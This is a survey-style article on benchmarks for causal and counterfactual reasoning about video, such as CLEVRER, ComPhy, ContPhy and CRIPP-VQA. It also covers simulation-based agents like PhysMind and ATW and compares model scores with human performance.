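The models also received different inputs. The Gemini models got the video, while the GPT, Qwen and GLM models got eight evenly spaced frames from a five-second clip, roughly one every 0.6 seconds. If two objects collide and separate between frames, the model has to infer the collision from the change in their paths. GPT-5.5 outscored Gemini with less visual input, so its lead is probably real, and its score might rise with more frames.

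Extra training in video reasoning did not reliably help open models. Three of the four such models the group tested, VideoRFT, VideoThinker-R1 and Video-R1, scored between 19.74% and 28.43% overall, below the much larger Qwen model without that training. The fourth, Chain-of-Frames, got 84.42% of predictive questions right but only 33.48% of counterfactual ones.

The newest general models in the comparison are GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro. No CLEVRER scores appear to have been published for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model, so the table does not cover the flagship models of late 2026. With the same eight frames, GPT-4o scored 15.57% on counterfactual questions and GPT-5.5 scored 51.33%, which is a reason to expect newer models to score higher. The clips have also been public since 2019 and may be in any of these models' training data.

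### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

PhysMind and ATW are agents, programs in which a general model chooses which tools to run and reads the results. Both use Gemini-3-Flash, and neither research group trained any part of its agent on CLEVRER. Both depend on world simulation, rebuilding a filmed scene in a physics program so that the agent can run it forward or alter it.

PhysMind builds its world before it receives any question:

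1. A segmentation network, SAM 3, outlines each object through the clip. Gemini labels each one with a colour, material and shape.
2. Other networks estimate the camera's properties and the distance to each point in the picture, and build a three-dimensional model of every object.
3. A tracking network follows each object's position and orientation forwards and backwards through the clip. A correction step then aligns the objects with the surface they move on.
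4. A fitting program searches for the starting speeds, friction, bounciness and relative masses that best reproduce the tracked motion.
5. Gemini reads the question and chooses operations. For a counterfactual question it deletes the named object, and the program reruns the others with the same fitted properties.
6. Gemini answers from a list of the collisions and times that the rerun produced.

The fourth step is what Pearl calls abduction. Between collisions, PhysMind models each object as sliding in a straight line while friction slows it at a constant rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. An object with initial speed v covers a distance of vt − ½μgt² in t seconds and stops after v/(μg) seconds. At a collision, the speeds change according to the two masses and the bounciness e, which is the objects' separation speed divided by their approach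 speed.

The collision between balls A and B shows what the fit can recover. A weighs 1 kg and arrives at 3 m/s, and B leaves at

v = (1 + e) × 3 / (1 + m).

Suppose a 1 kg ball A hits a stationary ball B at 3 m/s, and B leaves at 2 m/s. B's speed alone doesn't determine its mass or the coefficient of restitution e, because B could weigh 2 kg in a collision that loses no energy (e = 1) or 1.25 kg in one with e = 0.5. If the video also shows A rolling back at 1 m/s, conservation of momentum gives 3 = −1 + 2m, so B weighs 2 kg. The balls approach and separate at the same speed, so e = 1. Doubling both masses wouldn't change the motion, so PhysMind fits mass ratios instead of masses. For objects that never touch in the clip but might if another object were removed, it has to use values from objects that look similar.

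ATW follows the same broad plan but leaves more decisions to the agent. The agent receives the questions with the video and decides which objects matter and whether to treat each as rigid, soft, cloth, rope or fluid. To estimate the physical parameters, it simulates a batch of guesses, keeps those whose motion is closest to the tracks, and draws the next batch around them. If the simulated motion still doesn't match, it can correct an object's outline, its identity or the choice of physical model. It then freezes the simulated world and turns to the questions. It can continue the simulation past the end of the clip for a predictive question, or run a copy without one object for a counterfactual question. It can also check the results and run another test before answering.

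### How good the simulation has to be

A poorly fitted simulator is close to useless for counterfactual questions. Zeng and colleagues compared three ways of setting the physical properties in the same simulator on 100 scenes.

| Method | Median error in the simulated paths | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default values | 29 cm | 25.56% | 97.14% | 1.08% |
| Random search | 3.5 cm | 41.67% | 91.43% | 27.03% |
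| ATW's search | 0.8 cm | 86.11% | 94.29% | 75.14% |

Random search was allowed the same number of simulations as ATW's method, and its paths were off by only a few centimetres, but its counterfactual score was 48 points lower. A very small difference in position can determine whether two objects collide, and every later collision depends on that outcome.

With default values, the counterfactual score was far below the 10% expected from guessing. The agent still judged 50.23% of individual options correctly, a pattern like TbD-net's in 2019. It may have given nearly every option in a question the same answer because the simulated objects rarely collided. Predictive accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, probably because predictive questions depend mostly on the objects' positions and motion at the end of the clip, which the tracks already supply.

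The choice of physics program also affects accuracy. ATW's search method reached 82.76% overall accuracy on these scenes with ATW's own physics, 73.79% with the widely used simulator MuJoCo, and 53.56% with PhysMind's physics. PhysMind's accuracy on 100 scenes fell from 73.10% to 30.80% when Yang and colleagues replaced its exact formulas with a simulation that advances in small fixed steps.

PhysMind's errors nearly always come from the reconstruction. Yang and colleagues traced each of its 117 errors on those scenes to the earliest visible fault. About 32% began with a wrong outline or position, 28% with a bad fit to the observed motion, 20% with small deviations that grew over time, and 13% with objects that were visible too briefly. Under 8% had other causes, including mistakes in reading the question or the results.

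### What the simulator adds to the model

Zeng and colleagues also tested which parts of ATW mattered, again on 100 scenes. Gemini-3-Flash answered 35.40% of all questions correctly when given only the video, and 42.07% when also given ATW's outlines, tracks and geometry but no simulator. A version that built a simulated world once and ran it without correcting it got 75.40%, and the full agent got 82.30%.

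Simulation helps most on counterfactual questions. Structured perception without a simulator scored 9.73% (18 of 185 questions), which is what random answers would get, while the single simulated world scored 70.81% (131 of 185). Similarly, PhysMind's counterfactual score fell from 71.89% to 16.22% when it had the tracked paths but couldn't run the simulation, while its predictive score barely changed (60.00% with the simulation, 61.43% without).

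These results are strong evidence that a simulator helps an agent answer CLEVRER's counterfactual questions, but weaker evidence about Gemini's own reasoning. Of Pearl's three steps, the fitting program does the abduction and the simulator does the prediction. Gemini still has to turn "without the blue cylinder" into the right deletion, choose which collisions to look up, and match them to the options. This is a real part of causal reasoning, but the fitting program and simulator handle the hard physics. The scores also depend more on the agent than on the model inside it. When Zeng and colleagues swapped Gemini for Qwen3-VL-235B, ATW's overall accuracy on these scenes fell from 82.30% to 76.32%, while the two models without ATW scored 35.40% and 38.85%.

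PhysMind's explanatory score is also partly due to its designers' instructions to Gemini, which include rules for deciding which event caused which. An event that happens at the same time as the target event or later is never responsible for it. An earlier event can be responsible if it shares an object with the target event or if a contact in between links the two. This is close to CLEVRER's own rule for responsibility, so Gemini only has to apply a definition it was given.

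Most counterfactual options need no rerun, so a model that could identify collisions from the tracks should have done much better than chance even without a simulator. Gemini scored only 9.73%, which suggests that it failed earlier, when turning lists of positions into events, so the score doesn't measure how badly it reasons about counterfactuals. The simulator helped with both event detection and counterfactual reasoning because it returned the collisions directly. Giving the model the list of observed collisions, but no simulator, would separate the two problems.

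Ishay and colleagues ran a similar test with older language models, using written descriptions of scenes from CRAFT, another set of simulated videos, with falling and sliding objects. On counterfactual questions that the listed events were enough to answer, GPT-3.5 got 57.6% right on CRAFT's easier split, and 91.6% when the researchers reworded the questions to ask simply what had happened. GPT-4 got 92.6% and 93.0%. GPT-3.5 apparently had the facts it needed but often answered as if the removal had changed them, while GPT-4 mostly avoided this error without the rewording. A stronger model may therefore need a simulator for fewer of the questions, though the Tsinghua group did not test a version of ATW that uses GPT-5.5.

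Cost is one practical argument for the simulator. PhysMind spent about 1.7 cents on model calls per CLEVRER question, while GPT-5.5 cost 6.3 times as much and scored lower. The 1.7 cents covers only calls to the general model, not the computing time for segmentation, tracking and fitting.

The advantage is less certain on other scenes, because CLEVRER's simple, simulated clips suit this approach unusually well. On ContPhy, whose scenes contain fluids, cloth, ropes and soft balls, GPT-5.5 beat ATW on counterfactual questions. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (Wang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of simulator, a video generator that produces footage of the altered scene, on flowing liquid and bouncing balls. The generator beat step-by-step reasoning in words on counterfactual questions, by 10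 points for liquids with Gemini 3 Pro. It did worse on questions about the properties of bouncing balls, by as much as 27 points.

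## What did later simulated benchmarks add?

CLEVRER contains only hard, solid objects. It describes every cause with the phrase "responsible for" and uses a rule to decide which events fit that phrase. The objects' hidden properties don't vary, so a model never has to work out which of two objects is heavier. Four later benchmarks each address one of these limits. They date from 2020 to 2024, and most of their published scores come from networks that are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly useful for understanding the tests.

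### CRAFT: causing, enabling and preventing

*CRAFT* (Ates, Atesoglu and colleagues, 2020) distinguished between causing, enabling and preventing an event, where CLEVRER had used a single idea of responsibility. In CRAFT's two-dimensional scenes, boxes, triangles and circles fall under gravity, roll down ramps, land on platforms and drop into baskets. The dataset has 9,917 ten-second videos, simulated from 20 scene layouts, and 57,524 automatically generated questions. Some questions are descriptive or counterfactual, as in CLEVRER. Others ask whether one object caused, enabled or prevented what happened to another, as in "Does the small brown sphere cause the tiny yellow box to enter the basket?"

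The three verbs come from force dynamics, a theory in linguistics and psychology of how people understand causes. It describes a causal event as an interaction between an affector, the object that acts, and a patient, the object it acts on. The choice of verb depends partly on what the patient was already tending to do. A program can't observe a tendency, so Ates and colleagues used the patient's velocity at the start of the clip, counting the patient as "intending" to reach the goal only if it was already moving. The program also reruns every video with each object removed in turn, to show what would have happened without the affector.

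The same box, circle and basket can illustrate all three verbs.

| What happens | Box at the start | Without the circle | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The box sits on a ledge until the circle knocks it into the basket | At rest | Box stays out | Cause |
| The box rolls towards the basket, and a push from the circle gets it there | Moving | Box stops short | Enable |
| The box rolls towards the basket, and the circle blocks it | Moving | Box goes in | Prevent |

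If the box goes in with or without the circle, none of the verbs "cause", "enable" and "prevent" applies. The but-for test cannot distinguish causing from enabling, because in both cases the box would have stayed out without the circle. They differ only in the starting velocity. CLEVRER's explanatory questions ask only about events that took place, so they have no counterpart to prevention.

Starting velocity is a crude measure of tendency. If a box drops from rest directly above the basket and the circle knocks it aside, most people would say that the circle prevented it from going in. But the box had no starting velocity, so under CRAFT's definition it had no intention for the circle to block.

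Ates and colleagues also found that people did badly on some early questions because tiny changes in a scene led to very different outcomes. The cup in the earlier example would raise the same problem if ball B weighed almost exactly 1 kg. They nudged each moving object slightly at random, reran the scene, and discarded any question whose answer changed. This makes a wrong answer less likely to come from a small error in judging a speed.

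The networks of the time made little use of the videos. On scene layouts that were absent from training, the best one got 47.3% of questions right, a network given only the question got 44.5%, and a group of 56 adults got 76.6%. Another text-only network got 84.9% when Ates and colleagues gave it a correct written list of the collisions and other events in each clip, so most of the difficulty lay in seeing what happened. But on questions about causing, enabling and preventing, the same network got only 66.3%, probably because a list of what happened doesn't include what would have happened without the affector.

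### ComPhy: mass and charge that no single frame shows

*ComPhy* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2022) gave objects hidden properties, which an observer can learn only by watching the objects interact. Each object is either light (mass 1) or heavy (mass 5), and is positively charged, negatively charged or uncharged. Charged objects attract or repel each other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Of the 16 physical reasoning benchmarks that Melnik and colleagues surveyed, only ComPhy and CoPhy include such properties. CRIPP-VQA (2022) also has questions about hidden properties.

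ComPhy adds mass and charge, and neither can be inferred from an object's appearance, so a model can't simply memorise that red spheres are heavy. It must infer these properties from four two-second reference videos that accompany each five-second target video. In each reference video, two or three of the same objects, with the same masses and charges, interact under different starting conditions. The benchmark has 12,000 such sets and about 100,000 questions, half of them counterfactual.

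To see how a reference video reveals mass, suppose ball A slides at 3 m/s into a stationary ball B in a head-on collision that loses no kinetic energy.

| Masses | A after the collision | B after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both light | Stops | Moves off at 3 m/s |
| B heavy | Bounces back at 2 m/s | Moves off at 1 m/s |
| A heavy | Continues at 2 m/s | Moves off at 5 m/s |

Two heavy balls would collide in exactly the same way as two light ones. ComPhy avoids this ambiguity by allowing at most one heavy object in a video, so a viewer who sees one ball hit another and stop completely can conclude that both are light.

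In ComPhy, charge can be inferred from how objects move before they touch. Objects with opposite charges curve towards each other, and objects with the same charge veer apart. If two objects do neither, at least one of them is uncharged. Reversing every charge would leave the motion unchanged, so a viewer can tell only whether two charges are the same or opposite. ComPhy also allows at most one charged pair per set, so if A and B attract each other, a third object C must be uncharged.

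A model then has to combine the clues. For example, one reference video might show A and B attracting each other, while another shows C barely moving when B hits it. C is therefore heavy and uncharged, and A and B are light and oppositely charged. A question about the target video might be "If the rubber cylinder were lighter, which of the following would happen?" If C is the rubber cylinder, the model has to change C's mass from 5 to 1, keep everything else it inferred, and rerun the target scene. These are Pearl's three steps, and here the abduction step requires evidence from several videos.

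The questions are also harder than CLEVRER's to answer without counterfactual reasoning. They involve changing an object's mass or charge instead of removing the object. Chen and colleagues discarded questions about objects that interact with nothing, and such questions make up nearly half of CLEVRER's.

Chen and colleagues built CPL, a system that follows this procedure explicitly. One network estimates masses and relative charges from the paths in each video, and the system merges the estimates into a single graph of the objects. Another network predicts the motion frame by frame from those properties. The table gives per-question accuracy in percent.

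| System | Factual | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.7 | 22.6 | 9.1 |
| Text-only network | 39.0 | 28.7 | 12.5 |
| Aloe, with reference videos | 57.7 | 37.1 | 22.2 |
| CPL | 80.5 | 56.4 | 29.1 |
| CPL, given the true properties | 100 | 74.0 | 35.3 |
| People (14 participants) | 90.6 | 75.9 | 52.9 |

Aloe, the network without a simulator, got 75.6% of CLEVRER's counterfactual questions right but 22.2% of ComPhy's. It scored almost as well without the reference videos (20.8%). Chen and colleagues had trained it on ComPhy's videos, in which mass and charge vary from set to set. They suggest that networks of this kind, which learn from large numbers of videos and questions, have trouble working out new properties from a few examples. CPL, which had labels for mass and charge in training, did this much better, identifying about 90% of masses and of charge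 relations correctly. A similar network that saw only the target video identified 59% and 70%.

Giving CPL the true hidden properties raised its counterfactual score by only six points, so inferring them was not its main weakness. Its predictions of motion went wrong over longer periods. People got only about half of the counterfactual questions fully right.

### CLEVRER-Humans: what people count as a cause

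Under CLEVRER's rule, an earlier event is responsible for a later one if they share an object, directly or through a chain of other events. *CLEVRER-Humans* keeps the videos but replaces the rule with human judgments, recorded as causal event graphs. Each node in a graph is a sentence describing an event in the clip, and each arrow runs from an event to one that people thought it caused.

The researchers built the graphs in three stages:

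1. In the event cloze task, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, watched a video and filled a gap in a sentence. It could be a missing effect, as in "____ because the yellow cylinder collides with the purple square", or a missing cause. Whatever a worker wrote could become the prompt for the next sentence, so each graph grew outwards from a single event. This produced 1,724 descriptions of 100 videos.
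2. Networks trained on those descriptions wrote similar ones for other videos, working from the exact paths of the objects.
3. Other workers threw out descriptions that were wrong or ungrammatical. For each remaining pair of events, they rated how far one was responsible for the other, from 1 ("not responsible at all") to 5 ("extremely responsible"). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a cause.

Because workers chose which events to mention, the graphs include events such as objects starting to move, changing direction or narrowly missing each other, and the descriptions use 31 verbs, whereas CLEVRER has three kinds of event. The benchmark covers 1,108 videos, with 21,167 rated pairs of events but only 1,076 questions. One question asks what made a silver object start to move, and the options include a red sphere moving towards a cyan object and a yellow ball standing still.

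On a sample of 50 videos, people accepted 62% of the causal links that CLEVRER's rule assigns, and the rule covered 96% of the links that people drew. The rule therefore rarely misses something that people regard as a cause, but it often assigns causes that they reject, at least with a cut-off of 4 on the scale.

Two of the disagreements between people and the rule have different explanations. In one clip, a metal sphere is responsible under the rule for a rubber sphere leaving the scene. People disagreed because the rubber sphere would have left anyway, which means the metal sphere fails the but-for test. In the other clip, the question is what made a rubber cube collide with a green object, and the presence of a cyan object is a correct answer under the rule. People rejected that answer, apparently because a collision with the cyan object was a more direct cause than its presence. If that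 collision sent the cube into the green object, the cyan object's presence passes the but-for test. People seem to want a cause to be direct as well as necessary, so neither the rule nor the but-for test fully matches what they mean by "responsible".

*CLEVRER-Humans* also compares human judgments with labels from a counterfactual test, and concludes that the rule matches the judgments more closely than the test does. This comparison is hard to trust. If the percentages all describe the same pairs of events, the links that both the rule and the test label as causal outnumber all the links that the test labels as causal, which is impossible. The written definition of the test also appears to be backwards, since it counts A as a cause of B if B happens even without A.

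The mismatch between the rule and human judgment affects how to interpret CLEVRER's explanatory scores. A model that judged causes exactly as these workers did would lose marks for rejecting links that the rule includes. PhysMind, the agent built by Yang and colleagues, avoids this loss because its instructions resemble the rule.

Early systems did little or no better on CLEVRER-Humans than answering no to every option. Each question has two options, and always answering no gets 31.6% of questions fully right. NS-DR got 32.0%, VRDP 31.6% and Aloe 26.9%, although all three had scored between 79% and 96% on CLEVRER's explanatory questions. People got 71.4%. These results are weak evidence about causal reasoning, because the systems had learned to read questions from CLEVRER's 82-word vocabulary and the new questions use 219 different words. VRDP's score matches that of always answering no,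 which suggests that it couldn't understand the text. A current multimodal model would know all the words, so its errors would be better evidence of how well it judges causes.

### ContPhy: liquids, cloth, ropes and soft balls

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ContPhy*, moved beyond rigid objects. They simulated 500 videos of each of four set-ups:

- Coloured liquids of different densities pour from the top of a device like an hourglass, run along sloping sticks and collect in containers.
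- Two cloths slide over standing objects, which may topple underneath.
- Weights hang from a system of ropes and pulleys.
- Soft balls bounce off walls, lose their shape and drop into pits.

The 2,000 videos come with 6,500 questions. About 46% are about physical properties, 22% are predictive and 20% are counterfactual, such as "If the brown stick were removed, which stick would pink fluid pass?" The remaining 11% are goal-driven, a type that CLEVRER lacks. For example, "What can we do to make the pink ball drop into the right pit?" requires a model to consider several interventions and pick one that works.

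The category names only roughly describe what the questions test. Some property questions only require counting the sticks in a video. Density isn't directly visible, but the lighter liquid floats on the heavier one, and some of the instructions that Zheng and colleagues wrote for the models explain that the last frame is usually enough to answer a density question. The "predictive" questions about cloth mostly ask what has happened out of sight, such as whether a plate under the cloth has fallen over.

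In 2024, GPT-4V and an early Gemini model each answered 5.1% of the counterfactual questions about liquids correctly, close to the 6.0% expected from random answers. People got 60.6% right. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested newer systems, including their own agent ATW, which uses simulation, on 1,950 questions about 600 videos.

| System | Property | Predictive | Counterfactual | Goal-driven | Overall |
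|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 40.53 | 31.50 | 12.92 | 13.90 | 28.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, blind | 47.47 | 41.26 | 23.16 | 29.34 | 37.90 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 60.00 | 43.90 | 23.16 | 22.39 | 42.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.80 | 46.54 | 30.51 | 27.41 | 45.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.47 | 50.81 | 69.49 | 69.11 | 67.03 |
| ATW | 81.73 | 62.20 | 63.03 | 67.18 | 70.56 |

The baseline for answering ContPhy's questions without the videos is high. Gemini-3-Flash scored less than five points higher overall with the videos, and nearly all of that gain came from property questions. Its counterfactual score was the same either way, and its goal-driven score was lower with the videos. A score in the high thirties on ContPhy is therefore no evidence that a model understood the footage. Chain-of-Frames, the open model that answered 84.42% of CLEVRER's predictive questions correctly, scored 36.62% overall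 on ContPhy, just below Gemini without the videos.

GPT-5.5 is the exception among the general models. It beats ATW, the simulating agent, by 6.5 points on counterfactual questions. Judging by the percentages, it got 312 of 449 right and ATW got 283. The lead is modest but probably real, especially since GPT-5.5 saw only eight frames of each video. The two are nearly level on goal-driven questions, and ATW's small overall lead comes from property and predictive questions.

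On CLEVRER the order was reversed, with ATW almost 24 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on counterfactual questions. One likely reason is that simulation helps less on ContPhy. On 100 ContPhy scenes, Gemini-3-Flash with ATW's perception tools but no simulator answered 51.38% of questions correctly. Building and running a simulated world once raised this to 59.08%, a gain of 7.7 points, compared with 33 points on CLEVRER.

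ContPhy's answers also seem to depend less on exact physics. Replacing default physical values with fitted ones raised ATW's counterfactual score from 56.16% to 63.01% on those scenes, compared with about 1% to 75% on CLEVRER. A few millimetres can determine whether two solid objects collide, but they usually don't change which stick a stream of liquid lands on. A model can often answer by tracing the liquid downhill, or by reasoning that a heavier weight on a pulley will sink and lift the other. GPT-5.5 may be good at this kind of reasoning, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

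In 2024, people scored between 60.6% (liquids) and 90.9% (soft balls) on counterfactual questions, so GPT-5.5's 69.49% is within the human range. The human scores come from only 460 answers by 16 people, and those answers covered all question types.

### What simulation buys and what it costs

Rerunning a simulated scene with one change gives a definite answer to a counterfactual question. CRAFT's program removes each object in turn, ComPhy's reverses a charge, and ContPhy's makes a weight heavier. Designers can also choose which cases to keep. Ates and colleagues dropped unstable scenes, and Chen and colleagues made sure that the reference videos contained enough evidence. *InfiniteWorld* (2026) also varies the simulated physics, to separate what a model already knows about how objects behave from what it learns by watching the clip. But a rerun cannot settle which of several events should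 be called the cause, so *CLEVRER-Humans* used human judgments.

Simulation also makes it easy to balance the answers, because a program can generate extra questions and keep the ones that make each answer about equally common. CRAFT and ContPhy both do this, with mixed results. On ContPhy's counterfactual questions about ropes, a network trained on the text alone got 46.0% right, compared with 14.7% for random answers and 50.7% for the best network with video. A network can still learn which answers tend to go with which wording, even if every answer is equally common overall.

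The later simulated benchmarks cover a limited variety of scenes. *PhysicsMind* (2026), a benchmark with real and simulated set-ups that is separate from the PhysMind agent, criticises most earlier physical reasoning benchmarks for template questions and narrow sets of scenarios. CRAFT has 20 layouts and ContPhy has four set-ups, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real interactions involve more objects and physical factors than ContPhy does. Networks trained on a narrow set of scenes can fail on slightly different ones. On CRAFT, the network that did best on familiar layouts fell from 53.0% to 46.5% on new ones, close to the 44.5% of the text-only network. On ComPhy, Aloe and CPL both lost much of their accuracy when the scenes had six to eight objects instead of three to five.

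## What separates an explicit visual question from an implicit causal one?

The answer to an explicit visual question, such as "What colour is ball B?", is visible in the footage. A viewer has to infer the answer to an implicit causal question, such as "Is ball B heavier than ball A?", from causes, effects or hidden properties. Researchers broadly agree on this contrast but define the boundary differently, and some call a question implicit even if it has nothing to do with causes. Models may therefore score low on two benchmarks' "implicit" questions for different reasons.

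### Different meanings of "implicit"

*CRIPP-VQA* (Patel, Gokhale and colleagues, 2022), which uses simulated videos of colliding cubes and spheres, defines a property as implicit if a camera can't record it. Mass and friction are therefore implicit, while colour, shape and texture are explicit. For example, a video of a stone rolling down a hill shows the stone's colour and path but not its weight.

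Testa, Bonetta and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to causes in *All-in-one*. Their benchmark, MAIA, has 2,400 questions in Italian about 100 YouTube clips of around 30 seconds each, and 200 of the questions are causal. Half of the causal questions are explicit. If a clip shows an angry person throwing a glass on the floor, the answer to "Why did the glass break?" is on screen. The other half are implicit. If a clip shows someone picking up an umbrella on the way out, the viewer has to infer the reason, which is that it might be raining.

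Editing the video can also make a question implicit. In *Looking Beyond Visible Cues*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the I-VQA benchmark from existing video questions by cutting the stretch of video that annotators had marked as containing the evidence for each answer, plus a small margin on each side. They left the questions unchanged, so a viewer has to answer ones such as "Why did the man in black in the kitchen start laughing?" from what happens before and after the gap.

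*ImplicitQA* (Swetha, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains about 1,000 questions on film clips that can't be answered from any single frame. One question is which way some black bullets are moving relative to a man in a red hat, the video game character Mario. Princess Peach is running towards Mario and the bullets are flying at her, so the answer is "away from him". Answering this requires combining several shots, but no reasoning about causes. *VRR-QA* (Swetha, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which presented the benchmark at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, describes its subject as "visual relational reasoning", which fits questions like this one better.

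*MMR-V* (2025), another video benchmark, nearly reverses that definition. Its implicit questions are about hidden meaning, such as a metaphor, while its explicit questions are about details shown in the video, even if they are scattered over many frames and take careful looking and logic to combine. Working out the layout of a room from several shots counts as implicit reasoning in ImplicitQA but explicit reasoning in MMR-V.

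In two other papers, the picture shows what the request leaves out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives models instructions with an unstated problem, such as "Turn off the computer and store it away" when there are several computers on the desk. *Position* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls a question implicit if it doesn't name the evidence needed to answer it. Its example is "What is the diameter of this badge?", about a photo that also shows a coin. Once a model notices the coin without being told to look for it, it needs only geometry. If the coin is known to be 24 mm wide and the badge looks one and a half times as wide, the badge measures about 36 mm.

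### A way to sort the questions

One practical test works for all of these cases:

1. List the facts that an answer needs.
2. Mark the ones that are visible in the footage.
3. For each missing fact, check whether it follows only through a causal step, meaning an inference from a cause to its effect, from an effect back to its cause, or from the way something behaves to a hidden property.

A "fact" here is an object, an event or a property. Causal links between events don't count, because no frame shows them and counting them would make every causal question implicit.

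In a longer version of the clip with the two balls, a hand puts a marble in a drawer and shuts it. Ball A then rolls across the table, hits ball B head-on and bounces back. Ball B rolls on and knocks over the cup.

| Question | Fact needed | On screen? | How the missing fact follows | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is ball B? | B's colour | Yes | Nothing missing | Explicit, not causal |
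| Why did the cup fall? | B hit the cup just before it fell | Yes | Nothing missing | Explicit, causal |
| Where is the marble now? | The marble is in the closed drawer | No | It went in, and nobody opened the drawer | Implicit, not causal |
| Is ball B heavier than ball A? | The balls' relative mass | No | A bounced back, which happens only if B is heavier | Implicit, causal |

The question about the cup is at Pearl's counterfactual level, but it is still explicit because everything the answer mentions is on screen. The question about the marble is a borderline case. Most people would call it keeping track of an object, though one could argue that it relies on the causal assumption that the marble stays in the drawer because nothing acted on it.

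The test doesn't always match the benchmarks' labels. MAIA separates "implicit" questions from causal ones. One of its implicit examples involves a pen that someone has put in a drawer, which is the same kind of case as the marble. In another, a person comes through the front door soaking wet with a dripping umbrella, and the question is what the weather is like outside. The viewer infers the cause, rain, from its effects, so this is an implicit causal question despite its label.

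Whether a question is visual or causal also depends on what the viewer already knows. CRIPP-VQA has only 12 kinds of object, and each kind has a fixed mass, so every teal aluminium cube is light. A person watching one video has to infer a cube's mass from its collisions. A network trained on 4,000 of the videos could instead learn that teal aluminium cubes are light and identify them by colour, shape and texture. ComPhy prevents this by varying the masses from one set of videos to the next.

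A question can also require causal reasoning without requiring the video. One MAIA example is about what would happen to an outdoor concert if a violent thunderstorm started. On MAIA's counterfactual questions, the open model Qwen2.5-VL picked the true statement from a pair 86% of the time when Testa and colleagues gave it a completely black video, and 80% of the time with the real one. The sorting test therefore needs a blind baseline alongside it.

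### How much harder are questions with hidden answers?

Patel and colleagues designed CRIPP-VQA to compare questions about visible properties with questions that depend on hidden ones. Each five-second video shows five or six objects, one of which is moving at the start. Each object has a mass of 2 or 14. Videos averaged about 4.0 collisions when the first was a heavy object hitting a light one, compared with 1.8 when it was a light object hitting a heavy one.

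The descriptive questions involve only visible things, never mass. The counterfactual questions are about which collisions would happen if an object were removed, added or replaced with another kind. The planning questions require a model to choose such a change to cause or prevent a collision, and the simulator checks whether the choice works. The table gives accuracy in percent. The best network is a modified version of Aloe, which did well on CLEVRER without a simulator.

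| Question type | Random answers | Blind network | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 8.5 | 53.8 | 71.0 |
| Counterfactual, remove (per question) | 7.2 | 20.2 | 33.6 |
| Counterfactual, replace (per question) | 3.3 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Counterfactual, add (per question) | 9.4 | 15.9 | 39.7 |
| Planning | 7.4 | 8.1 | 32.6 |

Patel and colleagues interpret the drop from 71.0% to the lower scores as a gap between explicit and implicit properties. Six volunteers had difficulty with the same question types, scoring 90.0% on descriptive questions, 78.9% on counterfactual ones and 58.9% on planning ones. Scores on CausalVQA, a benchmark of filmed video, show a similar gap between descriptive and reasoning questions.

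The gap is real, but hidden mass may explain little of it. More than half of the descriptive questions could be answered without the video. The best network beat the one that did not see the video by 17 points on those questions, 24 on questions about adding an object, and 25 on planning questions. Counterfactual questions are also harder when hidden mass plays no part, since Aloe scored lower on them in CLEVRER.

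Comparing first collisions with later ones is closer to a test of hidden mass, because the first collision in a video depends mostly on where the moving object is heading, while later ones depend on how hard the objects push each other. On questions about removing an object, the network correctly recognised 90.5% of the first collisions that would happen but only 62.5% of the later ones. For replaced objects the figures were 75.4% and 66.0%, and for added ones 55.5% and 41.0%. The network could be doing worse on later collisions because it doesn't know the masses, or because its small errors in position grow with time, as NS-DR's did on CLEVRER. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The questions about replacing an object are better evidence because they can swap a light object for a heavy one, and on those the video added less than five points to the blind score.

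MAIA has 100 explicit and 100 implicit causal questions, but Testa and colleagues merged the two groups because the causal category was difficult, and reported one score for both. Separate scores would have been hard to interpret anyway. The student who wrote the questions wrote explicit ones for the first 50 videos and implicit ones for the other 50, so any difference could have come from the videos.

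Causal questions do not appear unusually hard in the merged score. Qwen2.5-VL, the best of the four small open models tested, chose the true statement for 89% of the causal items, against 84% across all categories. When it answered in its own words, with GPT-4o as judge, it got 71% of the causal questions right, against 61% overall. On MAIA's separate "implicit" category, it got 55% for things that had gone out of view, like the pen, and 60% for things never shown, like the rain. In the table of results for choosing between statements with 32 frames of video, every model scored higher on causal questions than on average, although Testa and colleagues list causal questions among the difficult ones for all the models.

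Some of the 89% doesn't depend on the video. The same model scored 68% on the causal items with a black video, where guessing gives 50%, and 81% with just the first frame. A stricter measure gives credit only if the model gets all eight pairs of statements for a question right and answers the question correctly in its own words. By that measure, Qwen2.5-VL got 41% of the causal questions right with the full 32 frames and 5% with a black video.

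I-VQA has the largest gap between models and people. People answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, while none of the models that Chen, Liu and colleagues tested scored above about 55%. Random guessing gives 21%. GPT-4o scored 50.4% from the cut video alone and 54.4% when it also had written notes on what happens in the rest of the clip. The designers had removed questions that a model could answer without the video and questions whose answers nobody could infer from the remaining footage. Two reasoning models that received only the question and the options scored 23.5% and 22.7%, so models can infer little from the wording alone.

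The 40-point gap between models and people combines the effect of removing the evidence with any other difficulty 2025 models have in understanding filmed scenes. Testing the same models on the same questions with the uncut videos would separate the two. Some of the questions also aren't causal. For example, the answer to "What did the ladies do after they passed the men some things?" may follow from the usual order of events.

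### When nobody says what to look for

Yan and colleagues tested models on implicit and explicit versions of their questions. Each of their 654 items pairs an image with an instruction that has a hidden problem. In the implicit version, a model replies freely to the instruction, and another model, o1-mini, judges whether the reply deals with the problem. In the explicit version, the model answers a yes/no question about the problem itself, such as "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?" OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 83.48% of the explicit questions correctly but dealt with only 31.49% of the same problems in the implicit version.

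| Hidden problem | Items | o3, told (%) | o3, not told (%) | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't there | 142 | 96.47 | 28.16 | 68 |
| Several objects fit the description | 82 | 97.56 | 37.80 | 60 |
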